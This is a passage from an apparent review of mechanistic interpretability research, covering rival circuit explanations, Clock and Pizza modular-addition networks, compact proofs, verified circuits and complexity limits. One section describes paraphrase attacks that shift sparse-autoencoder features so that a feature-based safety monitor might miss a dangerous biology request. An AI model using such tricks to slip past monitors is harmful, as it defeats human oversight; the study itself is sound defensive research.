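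Redundancy makes the choice harder. Suppose the network also has a neuron h3 that duplicates h1, and the output becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2 − h3). The circuit made of h1 and h2 and the circuit made of h3 and h2 now each reproduce every output. They are equally small, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them, but an interchange intervention can settle the question. With the base (1, 1, 0) and the source (0, 1, 0), the algorithm's output falls to 0, but replacing h1 alone leaves the network's output at 1 because h3 is still on. The map therefore has to match P to both h1 and h3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines a similar case with two sufficient pathways and also finds that intervening on single components restores a unique answer where minimality does not.

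### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched networks small enough to check almost exhaustively, to find out how often such tests leave only one explanation. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They began as many researchers do, by looking for a circuit and then interpreting it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

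They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. These included alignments for both algorithms, so even this stricter test did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where the network implements it.

A single neuron shows how one network can have many labellings. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when exactly one is true and 0.9 when both are. If everything above 0.2 counts as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If only values above 0.6 count, it is an AND gate. Each choice then allows its own set of labels for the neurons in the next layer. But "counts how many inputs are true" describes this neuron better than either gate. Some of the 45,000 labellings may therefore result from forcing yes-or-no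 labels onto neurons that respond by degrees.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit labelling, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each gate. That gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same neurons, also have fewer explanations. However, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

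These counts show that the usual tests are weak on tiny logical tasks. XOR has only four input pairs, ignoring the small amount of noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The rotation formula for addition modulo 113 has to give the right number for each of 113 candidate answers on each of 12,769 input pairs, so far fewer rival explanations should fit.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

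In the three-input example, the alignment map matched a variable to whole neurons. Real features are often spread across many neurons, so researchers usually let the map transform a layer's activations first, for example by rotating them, and then match variables to parts of the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under a few further conditions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

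The reason is similar to the one behind Putnam's rock. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store that value in the part assigned to the variable. After a swap, the reversed map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce different activations for different inputs. The small network above was an exception because its hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic almost surely have different activations for every input, so they are not exceptions.

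The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also aligned an algorithm with networks that don't. One experiment used the "John and Mary" task, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues used a small neural network as the map and reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with two small models that never learn the task. A larger model began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training.

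Such a fit reveals little about the model, and two further results suggest how to detect the problem. Maps that the researchers trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. A map that had found a general mechanism should work on both. The researchers also found that less powerful maps were sufficient as the model learned. In the fully trained model, one or two layers were enough, and a linear map (one that only rotates or reflects the activations) came close to a perfect score. The power a map needs therefore provides information about the network, even when the score does not. In a separate task, one algorithm scored about 50 per cent with every map the researchers tried. They attribute this to the maps' limited size, so the theorem's perfect maps are not always easy to find.

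Allowing only linear maps removes most of the trivial fits, but it assumes that the network stores its features as directions, and networks seem to store some features in other ways. If an algorithm fails the test with a linear map, the network may not use that algorithm, or it may store one of the variables along a curve. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow, and know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. ARC's surprise accounting suggests one way, by counting the map as part of the explanation. An eight-layer map would then add far more bits than a single two-valued variable could save. However, researchers have not agreed on how to count the bits in a map.

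### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, but it had run a huge number of statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from machine learning, where sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

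The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value (the probability of such a result if the real network were no better than the copies) is

(k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies that all score worse, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

One experiment used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled pattern means "awful". In another model, however, probes for the location of a place did significantly better on the last layers than on the same layers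 with random weights.

This comparison identifies explanations that would fit almost any network. It gives no reason to prefer one of two explanations that both fit the trained network much better than the random networks, and the paper calls it a low bar.

### Clocks and pizzas

Sometimes two descriptions differ because the networks they describe work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some appeared to use the rotation method described earlier, which the researchers call the Clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but then used a different method, which the researchers call the Pizza.

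The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4, though nearer the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or equivalently which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. ReLU neurons can do this easily because it takes only absolute values, whereas adding angles requires multiplication.

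The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 3 and 9, although the answers are 6 and 12. This weakness appears in the formula for the score of a candidate answer c:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

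Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. One measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the score of the correct answer does not depend on a − b. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. Another, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly small changes to the two numbers' embeddings affect an output, and should be high if the network averages the embeddings. It was 99 per cent for the Pizza network and 33 per cent for the Clock network.

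They also cut the Pizza network down to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like decent evidence for the Clock.

### Whether the two are really different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the distinction. They examined hundreds of networks, including trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped each network's neurons by frequency and plotted each group's weighted sums, before the ReLU, for every pair of inputs. The Clock method should produce a circle, but both kinds of network produced a filled disc, the shape that results from adding pairs of points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues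 conclude that both kinds run the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

Their own data still show some difference between the two kinds of network. On a scale where the most dissimilar designs they tested were about 1.3 apart, the two kinds were only 0.21 apart for distance irrelevance, but 0.78 apart for gradient symmetricity. Neither measure classified every network correctly. Zhong and colleagues had themselves found networks that fell between the two methods, and could move from one method to the other by changing how much the network relied on learned attention. The evidence fits a range of related mechanisms better than two sharply separate ones.

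The answer also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats Clock and Pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found variation at a lower level. They changed how training divides the learning signal among neurons, which raised the number of neurons in effective use from about 154 to 254 out of 256 but left the circle-based algorithm the same. The larger circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while the smaller ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

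This dispute qualifies the best-known case of exact recovery. Both sides agree that the networks begin by placing numbers on circles and end with scores built from cosines, but disagree about the steps in between, where the rotation account was also least exact.

### Several algorithms or several descriptions

If Clock and Pizza are distinct, they are no obstacle to reducing a network to an algorithm. Different networks need different descriptions, just as two different sorting programs do.

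A network can also run several computations in parallel. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Their Pizza network also combined several imperfect copies of one method. It got 32.8 per cent of the answers right with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how the language model Llama-3.1-8B similarly adds with several circles at once. On a circle that repeats every 5 numbers, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle that repeats every 20 distinguishes them. A correct description of such a network has to list all the parallel computations and how they combine. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses several causal models, instead of one, to describe a network.

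The XOR network poses a different problem, because its rival descriptions assign incompatible jobs to the same neurons. Experiments can often distinguish this from parallel computation. Parallel computations use at least partly separate activations, so disabling one should leave the other working. Rival descriptions cannot both be right about what a neuron does, and each new kind of intervention might refute one of them. If no possible intervention could distinguish two descriptions, they may differ only in notation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motions.

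### Ways of choosing between rivals

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler or more general one. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging accounts of neural networks by such "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. One, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would spoil it. This helps us choose a description of the neuron that outputs 0, 0.4 or 0.9. Moving the cut-off changes the label from "AND" to "OR", which fits equally well, whereas "counts how many inputs are true" has no such arbitrary detail.

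Explanatory virtues such as simplicity do not always identify one best description. In the experiments on small networks, many incompatible circuits remained even after Méloux and colleagues considered simplicity. When a network contains two identical pathways, no virtue can distinguish between them. Simplicity also depends on the language of the description, since a formula that is short when written with sines and cosines may be long when written as logic gates.

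Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by testing whether two networks share an interpretation, which is easier than saying what the interpretation is. They make variants of each network by changing only parts that do not matter for the task. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the variant is closer only about half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and their score, called congruity, is close to 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

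They tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted, and each had 100 variants. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They then compared language models on the "John and Mary" task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to the large one.

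The method still has the earlier difficulties. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva need to know which parts of a network matter, and for the language models they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. They also compare activations by how well a linear map converts one network's into the other's, which again relies on the assumption about how networks store features. Two networks can also share an interpretation that nobody can write down.

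### Whether a formal account has to be unique

A description of a network can be exact without being unique. Each of the 45,000 labellings of the XOR circuits is a formal specification that someone can check. Similarly, many different source programs compile to the same machine code, and a decompiler succeeds if it returns any one of them. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation of a network needs only to predict its behaviour or help people control it.

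However, uniqueness matters when descriptions that agree on every test so far predict different results for the next one. In the network with the duplicate neuron, someone who believed that the circuit consisted of h1 and h2 would predict every output correctly. But if they deleted h1 to remove the AND function, they would fail, because h3 would still perform it. The same mistake in a language model could leave a dangerous behaviour in place after an edit that appeared to succeed.

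The question matters most to people who believe that a network really runs one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they need evidence that singles out that algorithm, though it does not reject their belief. If the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Researchers can still draw firm conclusions from what those explanations share. For example, if every remaining explanation of a circuit includes a step that compares two names, researchers can rely on that step without knowing the rest of the algorithm.

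For some purposes, one description is enough even if there are thousands of competing ones. Someone who wants to guarantee a limit on the number of errors a network makes needs only one description from which the guarantee follows.

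## Can a description be proved to hold?

The tests described so far compare an explanation with a network on a sample of inputs. A proof can also cover untested inputs. For a small enough network, the simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count its mistakes. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works, and no computer could do it for a language model.

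Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to make such proofs shorter. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy with far less computation than checking every input. If an explanation implies that a network treats a thousand inputs alike, a proof may need to check only one of them and put a limit on how far the network departs from the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, the limit is large and the guarantee is weak but still true. The length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore measure how good the explanation is.

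### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no ReLU neurons. On average, the networks give the correct output for 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The networks use a simple algorithm. The head gives each number a score, turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and copies each number to the output in proportion to its share. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 17, 13, 9 and 2, the 17 gets over 99 per cent of the attention. With 16 in place of 13, the 17 gets only about 77 per cent, so inputs are difficult when their largest numbers are close together.

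A compact proof for such a network has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one particular network. The first part is short and is written only once, so the length of the proof is roughly the program's running time. The program's design is based on an explanation of how the network works, but the guarantee holds even if that explanation is false.

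One program uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the network correctly answers 17 when the distracting numbers are all 5s and when they are all 12s, it will also be correct for a mixture of the two. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A second program also uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so the program uses the worst-case values instead of checking each one. Other programs replace the full table of attention scores with a single rising pattern plus a limit on the error.

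| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a single pattern for attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also limit the error in that pattern without multiplying out its matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

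The first shortcut works well, since it gives up less than 5 percentage points of accuracy and needs about four million times fewer operations. The later proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee much lower accuracy. The last two save little or no computation at this size, though in larger networks they would let the attention scores be checked with less computation.

Keeping track of quantities that vary together can make a guarantee much stronger. Suppose one term rises from 0 to 10 while another falls from 0 to −10, so that their sum is always 0. Minimising each term separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the shared variation into one of the terms before taking the minimum. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent guarantee would be 34.9 per cent.

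The guarantees also tend to be stronger for networks that the explanation fits better, meaning those whose attention scores lie closer to a single pattern. This holds even among proofs of the same length, but the relationship is loose. In the clearest case, closeness to the pattern explains 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

### Compounding structureless errors

A weak guarantee does not always mean the explanation is poor. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices of weights. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the main pattern in the result is about 500 times as strong as the next. They removed the clearest patterns from each of the four matrices, and the remaining numbers looked like noise. When multiplied together, these remainders change the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its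 score by about 7, so the remainders are usually too small to matter.

But a program has to multiply the matrices to compute the figure of 1.85, and the compact proof is supposed to avoid that work. A program that skips the multiplication has to assume that the errors in one matrix combine with those in the next in the worst possible way.

| Method of limiting the effect of the remainders | Largest possible effect on a difference between scores |
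|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Best shortcut found | 5.67 |
| Combine the most that each matrix can stretch a list of numbers | 43 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so as far as the crudest method can show, the network could be attending to any number. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. A deeper network has more steps at which errors could combine, and the only short reason they don't may be that they are unrelated.

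ARC's heuristic explanations are meant to avoid this problem. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders with random numbers of similar size, the largest effect was about 1.3. That is much closer to the true value than any of the shortcuts, but it could not serve as a guarantee because it is below that value.

A description can therefore be almost exactly right and still support only a weak proof.

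### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The networks that find the largest number contain no ReLU neurons, which are usually the hardest part of a network to describe briefly. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied these neurons in transformers that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Earlier researchers had described the numbers entering and leaving the layer of neurons, and had run the layer on every pair of inputs to show that it turned one into the other.

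Yip and colleagues found a reason. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own angle φ. If k is the frequency multiplied by 2π/59, the neuron's activation is roughly proportional to ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)), and its weight towards a candidate answer c is roughly proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The angle in the second formula is almost exactly twice the angle in the first. The neurons' angles are spread around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

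∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the familiar cosine score, which is highest at the correct answer.

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a sum that estimates the area under a curve. When a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced rectangles give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons shared among four frequencies, so its estimate can be much more accurate.

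This account leads to a proof that takes little computation. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the first term is easy to handle because it is linear. For the second, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the top of its rectangle is off by at most 2d. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons and gives an upper limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c.

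The true error is 3 to 5 per cent of the area, depending on the frequency, while the proved limit is 48 to 70 per cent. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to prove how far these errors cancel. In similar networks trained from other starting points, the median limit was 40 per cent where the rectangles fitted well, compared with 85 per cent for a naive method. The explanation therefore helps to tighten the limit, but the limit is still too loose to guarantee that the network's answers are correct.

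Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explains more of the variance in their network's scores than the Pizza formula does, 98 per cent against 86 per cent. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal favours the correct answer when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. A Pizza network with this correction produces scores that look like a Clock network's.

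### Using proofs to judge rival explanations

Proofs can also help when researchers disagree about the same networks, as they do about networks that multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, and multiplying two of them means carrying out one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues argued that these networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with every possible answer. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron tests a simple condition on the result, such as whether the second object ends up in fourth place. The neuron stays near zero if the condition is met, and otherwise fires and raises the scores of the answers that don't meet it.

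Wu, Jaburi and colleagues conclude in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. In their own account, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another, just as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. For five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This explains why networks learn this kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than a second kind, which needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

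Wu and colleagues test an account with a program that builds an idealised network following it exactly. The program calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network, and the most that the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. In the idealised network built from their own account, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so the program needs to run that network only once.

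Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The program based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any of them. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For about half of the networks, however, it also guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks did not fit the new account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points.

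The zeros do not refute Stander and colleagues' account, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues say that their version may have assumed the worst more often than necessary. But Stander and colleagues' supporting experiments are weak evidence too. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account could not fit, the results still seemed to support it. It is much harder to get a strong guarantee from a wrong explanation than to get supportive results from these experiments.

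### Circuits with guarantees for image classifiers

An image classifier has too many possible inputs to check one by one, but researchers can prove statements about a whole region of them. Verification software does this by passing ranges of values through a network. If both inputs to the AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) lie between 0.8 and 1, its output must lie between 0.6 and 1. The software repeats this kind of calculation layer by layer, using more refined methods to keep the ranges from becoming too wide.

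In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply such software to circuits. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy that contains only the circuit, with everything else set to zero. The software tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other for every image in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. Starting from the full network, they remove one part at a time and put it back if the proof no longer succeeds. For comparison, they run the same search but check each removal on sample images instead of with a proof.

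| Images | Parts in circuit (sampling) | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Parts in circuit (proof) | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

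Every circuit found with proofs matched the network throughout its region, and these circuits were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. The sampling search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed to match the network somewhere in the region. Hadad and colleagues also proved that some circuits keep matching the network when the activations outside them take any value the network could produce for a range of inputs. This addresses the earlier worry that a test's result depends on what researchers substitute for the missing parts.

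The guarantee shows that a circuit, a particular set of neurons or filters, is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour near certain images. It does not describe what each part of the circuit computes in a form a person could understand.

Hadad and colleagues also show how a search can stop too early. In one example, a network computes x2 by taking the XOR of several parts. One part outputs x2, and two others output x1. The circuit made of these three parts is correct, because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any single part breaks it, so a search that removes one part at a time would stop there. But removing both copies of x1 leaves a correct circuit with one part. They prove that a search cannot stop too early in this way if adding parts to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. They also show how to choose a stricter test of correctness that has this property, under a technical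 condition on the network's activations.

### Certified gaps in language models

Language models are much larger than these classifiers, and researchers usually read their features from a replacement network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether such readings survive small changes of wording, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a change. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists. If the lists share 15 features, for example, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6.

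They used attacks to look for harmful changes. When the attacks could replace a single word with a synonym, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 (about 11 of the 20 features stayed in the list) to 0.79 (about 18), depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

One of their examples is a request about how to "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology before the attack, and none did afterwards. A monitor that relied on those features might therefore have missed a dangerous request. However, the attack searched among mixtures of the activations that different wordings produce, and such a mixture may not correspond to any real sentence.

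A replacement network can have stable features and still be untrustworthy. If it always produced the same harmless features, their overlap would be perfect, but we would learn nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also certify a bound on the gap between the replacement and the layer it imitates. They enclose the activations from many paraphrases in a box and use verification software to find a number δ such that no output of the replacement differs from its target by more than δ anywhere in the box. In GPT-2, the certified gap was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. The attacks also found larger differences in later layers, so the growth cannot be due only to overestimation in the bounds.

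Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for the sixth layer of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of possible errors. This reduced the certified gap by about 90 per cent and the number of active features by 81 per cent, to an average of 13.9.

Even then, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the original 20 features that the feature would stay in the list. The test compares each feature's lowest possible activation in the box with the highest possible activation of every other feature, and a feature is proved to stay only if fewer than 20 others could overtake it. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the model, which changed its prediction of the next token for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, the most active features in a faithful replacement should change too.

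That is probably only part of the reason, because the model kept its prediction for the other 79 per cent. The proof also has to hold for every combination of activations in the box, including many that no paraphrase would produce. The result therefore does not show that the other 17 or 18 features would disappear in practice.

The certificates also cover only one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, researchers would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box used for the next. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the current box is about five times too small. Most of the results are for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, but the method also worked on individual layers of larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B.

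### Limits from complexity theory

Better software might extend these methods to larger networks, but some questions about networks are hard for any software. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method is fast if this time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would also give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

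Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise results about explaining a single prediction by the inputs that caused it. Finding the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction is easy for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network. Finding the smallest set of inputs that determines the prediction is NP-hard even for a decision tree, often considered the most readable kind of model. For a neural network, the same problem belongs to a complexity class that is probably harder still.

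Circuits raise similar difficulties. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports proofs that understanding a circuit stays hard even after many practical obstacles are removed, and that approximate answers are also hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to the search for circuits in artificial networks.

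The significance of such results depends on their assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These refutations leave P versus NP open.

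| Kind of result | Assumption | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method solves every case (NP-hardness) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected, because P ≠ NP is still unproved but widely believed |
| The problem stays hard even when one quantity, such as the size of the circuit, is small (W[1]-hardness) | FPT ≠ W[1], a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP | Not refuted, but no longer follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
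| Every method needs exponential time on some cases | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

The NP-hardness results about explanations of single predictions belong in the first row. The refutation also does not make NP-hard problems easy. A method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size 10,000.

These results concern the worst case. No fast method solves an NP-hard problem for every possible network, including networks designed to be confusing, but a method may still work well on the networks that training produces. Proving properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, yet the software that Hadad and colleagues used does so for small image classifiers. To find the smallest possible circuit, they also had to solve an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check), and existing solvers could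 often do this.

A weaker goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as one that works and has at least one part whose removal would break it. An empty circuit fails and the full network works, so adding parts in a fixed order must at some point turn a failing circuit into a working one. A binary search can find such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million parts. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts, and each test can take a lot of computation if it requires a proof.

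Finding an explanation can also be much harder than checking one. Gross and colleagues worked out by hand how their networks find the largest number, and the time this took does not count towards the length of the proof. A search that took years could still lead to a proof that takes seconds to check, provided that the network has a short enough explanation to find.

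## Is there a program to find, and does training find it?

A network may have no short explanation because its task has no short program, or because training did not find the one that exists. Matching a million names to random seven-digit phone numbers has no short program, because the numbers follow no rule and any procedure that gets them all right must store about 23 million bits. Sorting a list has a short program, and a network that learned to sort from examples could contain it. But the network might instead contain only many partial rules that give the right answer on most lists.

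Researchers can separate these possibilities by comparing networks that learned from data with networks that certainly contain a program, because someone put it there.

### Writing a program into a transformer

Bates's software turns Turing machines into networks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar compiler for transformers. It takes programs written in RASP, a small language built around the operations a transformer can carry out. Some RASP instructions change each item of a sequence separately, as a layer of neurons can. Others choose a set of positions for each item and average a value over those positions, as an attention head can.

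One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "xacx", it first marks each letter as 1, 0, 0 and 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into a layer of neurons and the averaging step into an attention head. The compiled model carries 14 numbers at each position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. Each variable has its own numbers, so the model has no superposition. Another program sorts a list by counting how many items are smaller than each item, then moving the item to the place given by that count.

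For tasks like these, there is a program that a transformer can run. Lindner and colleagues say that training could "in principle" produce weights that implement such a program, but that their models are not necessarily realistic.

In one of their experiments, they froze a compiled model and trained only a conversion that squeezed its running activations into fewer numbers. They trained the compressed model to match the original at every layer as well as in its output. The compressed models dropped features that the program did not need and stored the less important ones in superposition, which mixed the program's variables together even though the program itself was still known.

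Sun and Toneva describe later efforts to make compiled models more varied and realistic, including a set of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and methods that make the distribution of weights more like that of trained models. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) proposes training a network to translate compiled weights back into RASP, using Tracr to generate the training examples. Such a decompiler would be trained only on networks that contain programs, so it might output a program even for a network that doesn't contain one.

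Researchers can also constrain training so that it always produces a network that can be converted into a readable program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues did this with transformers. The resulting program does not necessarily perform well.

### Language models that write weights

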